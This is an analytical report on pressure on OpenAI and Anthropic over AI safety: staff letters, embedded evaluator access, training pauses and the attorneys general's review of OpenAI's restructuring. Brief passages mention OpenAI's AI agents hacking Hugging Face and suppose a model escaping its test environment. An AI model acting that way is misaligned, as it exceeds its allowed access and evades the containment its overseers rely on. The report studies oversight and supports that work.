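In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up government rewards for whistleblowing. The SEC can penalise companies whose agreements deter people from reporting violations to it, but its rule does not protect public warnings about AI. OpenAI had also withdrawn its harshest terms in May, before the complaint. The SEC investigates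 in private, so it is hard to tell what the complaint changed.

### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, a much larger group of employees at the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

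OpenAI employees provided 394 of the signatures, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Wang, who was then at OpenAI and had coined the term "pacing", guessed that 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies had signed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary. In their letter, they neither asked their employers to slow down immediately nor threatened to resign. Google's employees had been more confrontational in 2018, when they protested against a military contract until the company agreed not to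 renew it.

Companies could therefore endorse the letter while giving up almost nothing. Anthropic supported it through Amodei's signature. In a public statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that AI development might one day become so fast that the world would need to slow it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. An employees' petition puts little pressure on managers who sign it themselves, although critics can later quote the endorsement back at the company.

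### The promise of employee-like access

The companies made a more specific promise in September. Amodei called for slower development in an essay on 12 September and pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and can examine its systems and question its staff. The essay came after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord with a looser promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

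Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

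Anthropic came much closer to meeting its pledge on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what it had to remove. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it can publish.

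Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Neither account has been independently confirmed in public. The researchers also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In a letter to the SSC and other safety bodies at OpenAI, they urged the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR or to give evaluators much narrower access.

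On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR was included, so the researchers' worst fear did not come true. The others were Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The access was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's.

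| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
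| Publication | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

The rules on talking to staff may matter most. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak freely to Apollo's evaluators. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern therefore cannot use the evaluators as the confidential channel that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages.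 OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of the deal. As another safeguard, Transluce will give its complete findings, including those the public cannot see, to the SSC, which can halt a release.

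By the start of December, METR's team was working with Anthropic, while OpenAI had signed agreements for short pilots. Transluce was about to begin, and planned a fuller assessment for early 2027 on terms it had not yet settled.

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what the public can expect from such access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he accepted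 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic's own account of its rate of progress, though they still have to trust METR's assessment.

McCandlish also said that this review had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The report therefore should not be counted as a result of the pledge or of the public alarm that preceded it.

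### Why the companies paused training

Critics had long wanted AI companies to stop training more powerful models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of that training. Two days after the staff letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one type of training for two weeks, and in September, after another security incident, it again paused work on its most capable models. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Employees, officials and journalists were pressing the companies throughout this period, so each pause has several plausible causes.

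Internal records would be the best way to separate the effect of outside pressure from that of the managers' own reasons. If OpenAI's managers ordered the first pause as soon as they discovered the breach, before critics knew of it, outside pressure cannot explain the decision. Messages and minutes could also show what reasons the managers gave one another.

The scope and length of a pause are weaker evidence of why a company paused. A company fixing a security problem would stop the affected work and resume once its new controls worked, while one placating critics would make the pause conspicuous and wait for attention to fade. If OpenAI kept training after an equally serious breach that stayed secret, publicity would be the more likely reason for the pauses in 2026.

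The only public evidence of why the companies paused is Altman's explanation, some dates and the companies' own descriptions of what they stopped. This evidence suggests that the security incidents prompted the pauses. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, while public alarm was still growing. Its September pause applied to work in which models use software tools, which is how an agent can reach outside systems. The staff letter probably did not cause the first pause, because its signatories had asked for government help and not for companies to stop. Altman's explanation still calls for some caution, since a chief executive would rather seem to act on his own judgement than give in to critics. Pressure may also have affected how long the pauses lasted and how openly the companies described them.

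Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House accord and faced an alarmed public, yet Anthropic gave METR much wider access than OpenAI gave Transluce or Apollo. The accord cannot explain the difference, and Amodei had made his evaluator pledge 17 days before signing it. The researchers' departures may have prompted him, but Anthropic had already invited METR in for the earlier review. METR also had some leverage, because Anthropic needed a credible evaluator to agree to its terms. Both AI companies had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and Reuters' source said Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

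Altman's pledge looks more like a response to a rival, since he made it on the day of Amodei's essay. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited the accord but, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. California sued OpenAI in the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit probably did not prompt the programme, because OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts and would give details within weeks, and Transluce had announced its agreement on 13 November.

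OpenAI made that October statement one day after the three dismissed researchers published their letter, and said it agreed with their recommendations. This is the best evidence that employees influenced the programme. OpenAI kept to the timetable but did not grant the employee-like access the researchers had asked for.

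## How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI set out to end its nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the plan. Unlike watchdog groups and employees, who could only criticise the plan, they could ask a court to stop it. OpenAI changed the plan twice, and when the restructuring closed in October 2025, the nonprofit still chose the directors of the business and could halt the release of a model.

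### What charity law allowed the officials to do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes its founding certificate, which "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes and ruled out private benefit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore had a reason to examine the restructuring plan whether or not anyone campaigned against it.

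California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had similar powers because OpenAI has its headquarters in the state. California statutes let him investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and require its officers to testify under oath and produce financial records. Lawyers could have disputed which state's law applied. Delaware law governs OpenAI's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings, but the petitioners argued that California had the closer connection to the assets because OpenAI had built them up there. The question became less important because the two offices coordinated their reviews.

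Neither attorney general could block the deal without going to court. California has a special statute for sales by nonprofits that run health facilities, but it does not cover AI companies. A lawsuit might have sought the remedies that advocates proposed: an injunction against the restructuring, a full accounting and valuation of the charitable assets, their transfer to independent charities, and the removal of directors who had compromised the board's decision. A judge might have refused all of these. OpenAI's safest course was to get both officials to say that they would not object.

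### The plan to separate the business

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, so her office could examine both the plan's legality and the price the nonprofit would get. Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI and asked for a reply by 8 January 2025. When The Markup (2025) asked whether OpenAI had replied, a spokesperson declined to comment on "an ongoing investigation".

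On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) set out a plan to turn its existing business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run all of OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer be in control. OpenAI said this would leave the nonprofit better funded. Miles Brundage, its former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much room to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

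Three days later, Jennings disclosed her review in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI by filing an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, wanted the federal court in California to block the restructuring. He replied that Jennings's interest was welcome but late, and that it could not protect his own interests, according to Mealey's' *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

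The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) later described the officials' purpose as protecting the public interest in the new structure, while Musk wanted to stop the restructuring altogether. This difference made a settlement possible, because OpenAI could give the officials what they wanted and still complete a deal.

### What the advocates asked for

By April 2025 both reviews were under way, but OpenAI had not publicly changed its plan. On 9 April a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to sue. The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the coalition, which had about 60 members according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). Bloomberg Law called the petition a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond.

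The petitioners based their case on the idea of a charitable trust. California courts treat the assets of a charity as if a donor had given them for its stated purpose alone. The petitioners applied this to OpenAI in three steps:

1. Everything OpenAI built as a nonprofit, including its research and its team, belonged to the charitable purpose. In 2019 OpenAI moved most of this into a for-profit subsidiary, which was "technically acceptable" only because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.
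2. That control failed in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, but people with a financial interest in the company got him reinstated and forced out directors who had put the mission first.
3. The December plan would end the nonprofit's control in law as well, and put the assets in the hands of directors with no duty to the public.

The coalition wanted Bonta to have the assets valued at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for them in February. After the valuation, it wanted the assets moved to charities independent of OpenAI. It based this plan on what happened in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies and California regulators made sure that billions of dollars went to new, independent foundations.

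Later that month, Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of more than 30 legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, published a letter to both attorneys general. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, all Nobel laureates. The group relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals, because its founders created it for a limited purpose.

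OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Not for Private Gain* argued that control of a leading AI company served this purpose better than any amount of money could. It compared the restructuring plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

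The letter also gave the officials a reason to protect their own authority. They could enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, but once a PBC ran the business, enforcement would pass to its larger shareholders, who would usually want more profit.

The two groups therefore wanted different outcomes. The coalition wanted to get the charity's wealth away from OpenAI, even if the business then became independent. Not for Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep control, even if it was offered a fair price to give it up.

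### OpenAI's new plan and its defence

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control after all, though the business would still become a PBC. Ten days later, the company's lawyers told Bonta in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. The nonprofit would also have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission.

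The coalition was not satisfied. In a statement quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, the foundation's head, Fred Blackwell, said OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to an independent public trust. Not for Private Gain sent the officials a second letter on 12 May.

The petitioners had accurately described OpenAI's December plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. After they wrote, OpenAI changed the plan to keep the nonprofit in control. Its lawyers then criticised the petitioners for attacking the old plan, writing that it was "just not true" that the company planned to end the nonprofit's control. The lawyers also complained that the petition echoed competitors' arguments, and OpenAI later pursued that suspicion by sending subpoenas to some of its critics.

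The more important disagreement was over what the charity owned. OpenAI said that its charitable assets were mainly its financial stakes in the business, and that nobody had diverted those. The petitioners also counted the right to run the business as an asset. They had the better argument against the December plan, because buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, and OpenAI had described only an exchange of one financial stake for another. Control has value even though Musk's bid, which OpenAI called a sham, was poor evidence of a fair price because it came from a hostile competitor. The May plan largely avoided the problem, since a charity that keeps control doesn't need to be paid for it.

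OpenAI had stronger answers on other points. It said that the nonprofit had received fair value for the assets it gave up in 2019, based on an independent valuation. The petitioners had accepted that the 2019 structure was lawful on paper. OpenAI pointed out that the health-care cases relied on statutes that did not apply to it. The petitioners had also accused the nonprofit of breaking the terms of its federal tax exemption, but Bonta's office had said in April that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

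The petitioners thought that employees and investors had overruled the board in November 2023 to protect their money. OpenAI replied that virtually all of its employees had supported Altman, and that there was no reason to doubt their sincerity. Employees can believe in a chief executive and also own shares whose value depends on him, so their support does little to settle the disagreement. The more important fact for the attorneys general was that the board had used its formal power to dismiss Altman but had been unable to keep him out. If that happened again, a right to remove directors might be less effective in practice than on paper.

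OpenAI justified the restructuring mainly by saying it needed capital. It said that many investors had turned it down because its shares were unfamiliar and its returns capped, and that without more money it would lose to companies with no charitable mission. *Not for Private Gain* replied that beating competitors was not the charity's purpose. It added that OpenAI had never explained why a simpler share structure required ending nonprofit control.

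The final deal supports that narrower point. OpenAI removed the profit caps, kept the nonprofit in control and still completed the restructuring with its investors. But no court tested the legal arguments, because the attorneys general settled.

The May plan also left a large gap because the PBC's directors would have the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests, as OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta. Even directors chosen by the nonprofit could therefore lawfully trade some safety for profit.

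### Five more months of negotiation

On 5 September 2025 Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots, including the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They said the company's safeguards had not worked and asked for information about its safety precautions and governance. They also treated safe products as part of OpenAI's charitable mission, which their offices could enforce. The letter broadened a public argument that had mostly been about who would control the company and what its assets were worth to include how it treated its users.

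Bonta signed the memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The most important change since May was that the PBC's directors could consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security.

The deaths may have helped the officials get this term, since OpenAI would have found it awkward to resist publicly that autumn. But Jennings's office says that, from the start of the review, it wanted the safety mission to come first. Drafts from before and after 5 September would show whether the letter changed anything, but neither side has published them.

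### Why OpenAI was in a hurry

OpenAI's investors had made some of their money conditional on the restructuring. The company said in a court filing, quoted in Not for Private Gain, that some investors could withdraw funding commitments or demand their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI confirmed in its letter to Bonta that its recent investments depended on "near-term structure changes".

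OpenAI faced at least two funding deadlines for its restructuring. It had two years to restructure after its 2024 fundraising, or the money could become debt, according to TechBriefly's *California AG urged to block OpenAI for-profit move* (2025). The more urgent deadline came with a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025) reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure the full amount. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* also described the SoftBank money as contingent on the restructuring.

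These deadlines meant that even a lawsuit the officials might lose could hurt OpenAI. A temporary injunction that lasted past 31 December could have cost it part of the investment, even if a judge later found the restructuring lawful. Delay harmed the officials much less. Jennings's review took more than a year, and when it ended OpenAI had about two months left.

The threat was probably smaller than it looked from the headline figures, because investors can waive their own deadlines. They valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and by the time the restructuring closed the valuation was around $500 billion. Investors who had bought in at the lower price would have had little reason to give up a stake worth far more just to get their money back with interest. Those who had not yet paid had more freedom to walk away or ask for better terms. Even so, a lawsuit from two states would have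 complicated every later attempt to raise money, including a public offering.

The attorneys general also had reasons to settle. They might have lost in court, and Bonta did not want OpenAI to leave California. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists a commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he secured, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. Keeping a large employer may benefit California but not the rest of humanity, and an official who wants a company to stay has a reason to limit other demands.

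### Whose pressure changed the plan

Several groups wanted something from OpenAI in the same year. Comparing their demands with the result gives a first idea of who had influence.

| Who | What they wanted | What had happened by 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The attorneys general | The safety mission ahead of profit, nonprofit control, and fair treatment of the nonprofit | OpenAI accepted terms on all three |
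| Not for Private Gain | Nonprofit control, capped profits, and AGI in the nonprofit's hands | The nonprofit kept a weaker form of control; the caps went, and it got no right to govern AGI |
| The San Francisco Foundation's coalition | Assets moved to independent charities | OpenAI's own nonprofit kept them, as a 26% stake worth about $130 billion |
| Elon Musk | An end to the restructuring | It went ahead |
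| Investors | Conventional shares and, reportedly, an end to nonprofit control | They got the shares but not the end of nonprofit control |

The strongest case is for the officials' influence. Jennings's office says that OpenAI revised its first plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. OpenAI agrees, at least in part. In its May letter, it listed talks with both offices among the reasons for the new plan, and its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made "several changes as a result of those discussions".

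These statements may exaggerate the attorneys general's influence, because officials like to take credit and OpenAI had good reason to be polite to people who could sue it and would continue to supervise it. The table's list of Jennings's aims may also be selective, because it comes from an announcement her office wrote after the deal, when it knew which aims it had achieved.

In May OpenAI said directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, but in October it accepted that on safety they could not consider shareholders at all. This change in the documents is harder to attribute to causes other than the attorneys general, because investors had no obvious reason to want it. The advocates did, but only the attorneys general could make it a condition of not taking OpenAI to court.

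#### The advocates

Both officials had started work before the petition and the letter. Jennings's review was already six months old. Bonta has said that his investigation lasted a year and a half, which would put its start in spring 2024, before OpenAI's plan was public. The petitioners wrote that he had opened it in response to concerns that they and others had raised earlier, but nobody in his office has publicly confirmed this.

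The May announcement came 26 days after the petition and 12 days after Fortune reported the Not for Private Gain letter. This timing suggests, but only weakly, that public pressure influenced the decision. A board could hardly have designed a new structure for a company of that size in 12 days, so OpenAI had probably been considering one already.

Advocates may have had more effect on what the officials asked for. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Not for Private Gain wanted OpenAI to keep that promise, and the officials made the PBC adopt the charter. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that this was one of the key concessions, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The officials could have found the charter on OpenAI's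 website without help, but a detailed letter from well-known lawyers made it easier for them to insist on the charter and harder to approve a deal without it.

The advocates were least successful on the demands that would have cost investors the most. They failed to preserve the caps on profits and the rule that excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. That rule had let the nonprofit decide not to sell AGI. Not for Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

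#### Elon Musk

Musk's lawsuit did not stop the restructuring. A federal judge declined in March 2025 to block it while the case continued, and the case was still undecided when the attorneys general settled. Musk had also asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let him sue on the public's behalf with the attorney general's permission. Bonta's office refused in April. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) shows that the company's lawyers gave the refusal to the federal court the day after they received it.

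Elon Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets may have mattered more than his lawsuit. It put a public price of $97.4 billion on assets that OpenAI reportedly planned to exchange for a stake of about $30 billion. By keeping control, the nonprofit's directors avoided having to explain why they would accept so much less. OpenAI's lawyers made this connection when they told Bonta that the bid was irrelevant because control would not change hands.

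The bid also gave OpenAI's managers their own reason to keep power with the nonprofit. In February 2025, two months before the petition, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering new powers for the nonprofit's board that could help fend off a hostile takeover. Not for Private Gain cited this report in its November statement and noted that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the PBC. If these directors put the business first, the nonprofit's power to choose the PBC's board would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

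This is the best rival explanation of the May decision, but it relies on a press report about an option OpenAI was considering, and OpenAI has not published the board's minutes. It also doesn't explain the later safety terms, because a company can defeat a takeover without excluding profit from its safety decisions.

#### Microsoft and other investors

*What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* says investors had reportedly disliked nonprofit control ever since the board dismissed Altman, so their bargaining cannot explain why OpenAI kept it. Investors had more influence over the money and the timing. OpenAI needed a new agreement with Microsoft, which had extensive rights over its technology, and Fortune reported that the negotiations had caused tension between them.

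Microsoft and OpenAI announced their agreement on 28 October, the same day as Jennings's decision. Microsoft got a stake of about 27% and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI. In return, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its services. Because both negotiations ended together, it is hard to tell which one had delayed the restructuring.

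The attorneys general most clearly influenced the safety terms that OpenAI accepted between May and October. They probably also contributed to the May decision to leave the nonprofit in charge, but by then Musk's bid had given OpenAI's directors a separate reason to do so.

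## What OpenAI agreed to and whether it has been enforced

OpenAI made nearly the same promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It signed the California Department of Justice's 28-clause *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings made matching terms a condition of her statement of no objection. Not for Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September and listed a Delaware counterpart for every operative clause except two, which concern OpenAI's headquarters and its charitable assets in California. The clause numbers below are from the California memorandum.

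### Who decides on safety

Clause 8 is the most valuable term. It provides that the PBC's certificate of incorporation (its corporate charter) must require directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose the directors learn that a new model sometimes escapes from its test environment, and that a two-month delay to fix this would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the money against the risk and lawfully release the model. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the money as a benefit to shareholders, but they may consider it when asking whether a delay would be good for humanity. OpenAI has argued that it needs capital to stay ahead of companies with no charitable mission, so a director could sincerely believe that the $1 billion serves the mission.

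Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally prevent its release. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all the PBC's board meetings and must receive the information its directors get. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority.

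Clause 13 has attracted less attention, but the SSC may depend on it. Under this clause, the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

### Control, reports and advance notice

The nonprofit controls the PBC through special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell the company, change its mission or create other shares that carry a vote on directors (clause 7).

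Some duties are easy to check from outside. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board (14). The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year (17). Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year (18).

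Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California. He cannot veto these changes, but he has three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21 days start only once he has all the material facts (20). The notice requirement may be the most useful procedural term because it lets him act while he can still stop a deal.

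The San Francisco Superior Court settles any dispute about the MOU (24). The MOU has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent (27). However, the control terms last only as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, and clause 2 leaves the nonprofit's board free to give them up. The directors would presumably have to give 21 days' notice, because control of the PBC would change, and they would have to defend the decision as good for the mission.

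### What the nonprofit kept and lost

After the deal, Not for Private Gain compared the new structure with OpenAI's old one and with the plan of December 2024.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | It managed the business | None | It appoints the PBC's directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
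| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Broad, through the nonprofit | None | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

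The attorneys general now have authority over a smaller part of the business, but they may use it more. Under the old structure they could investigate if they chose to, while the new terms give them regular meetings and specific promises to check.

### The critics' objections

When OpenAI signed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the nonprofit's directors could use their power to remove PBC directors mostly on themselves. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

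The overlap matters less in law than it first appears, because clause 8 gives directors the same safety duty on both boards. Directors who attend both sets of meetings also hear about problems sooner. But if they spend most of their time on revenue and fundraising, they may find it hard to set those concerns aside when making safety decisions. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the SSC needed to be free of "any pull toward profits". The MOU's remedy is annual training on the directors' duties (21), given by outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer.

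The MOU also requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies (15). In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not for Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. A customer has some interest in keeping OpenAI's products cheap and available, though a director with a personal stake in an OpenAI supplier would have a more direct conflict.

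Advocates also allege conflicts of that kind. *OpenAI Report Card*, which they published a year after the deal, cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. It says Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. Clause 8 probably does not cover buying computer chips. Clause 16 requires conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy by September 2026.

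Another objection is that outsiders do not know exactly what the SSC can do. The MOU relies on a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published, and on "current practice" before the restructuring. Unlike the public, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is entitled to see the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right, so he can check whether OpenAI follows it.

Shareholders can also remove some of the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit started with 26% of the shares, so if it opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. If new share issues cut the nonprofit's holding to 15%, that figure would fall to about 78%. Only the nonprofit could appoint a replacement. The removal power is therefore a modest threat for now, although a director who wanted to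 keep the job might still avoid annoying large investors.

The mission-only rule's narrow scope is a more serious weakness. Not for Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying. OpenAI's directors could therefore oppose a safety law partly because it would reduce profits. The group also could not tell whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which might count as a safety matter or as an ordinary sale.

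The SSC could halt the release of an AGI system that it considered dangerous, but it has no clear power over who profits from a safe one. The nonprofit also lost its power to withhold AGI from Microsoft. Only Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods still depend on AGI, and they end when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). *Not for Private Gain* accepted that the nonprofit's control of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock-market listing, but argued that losing it defeated OpenAI's founding purpose.

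The nonprofit's new wealth may also affect its judgement. Its right to additional shares depends on the PBC's share value rising at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. Clause 8 forbids the PBC's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, but the nonprofit is a shareholder and can say it will spend the money on the mission.

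### What a breach would look like

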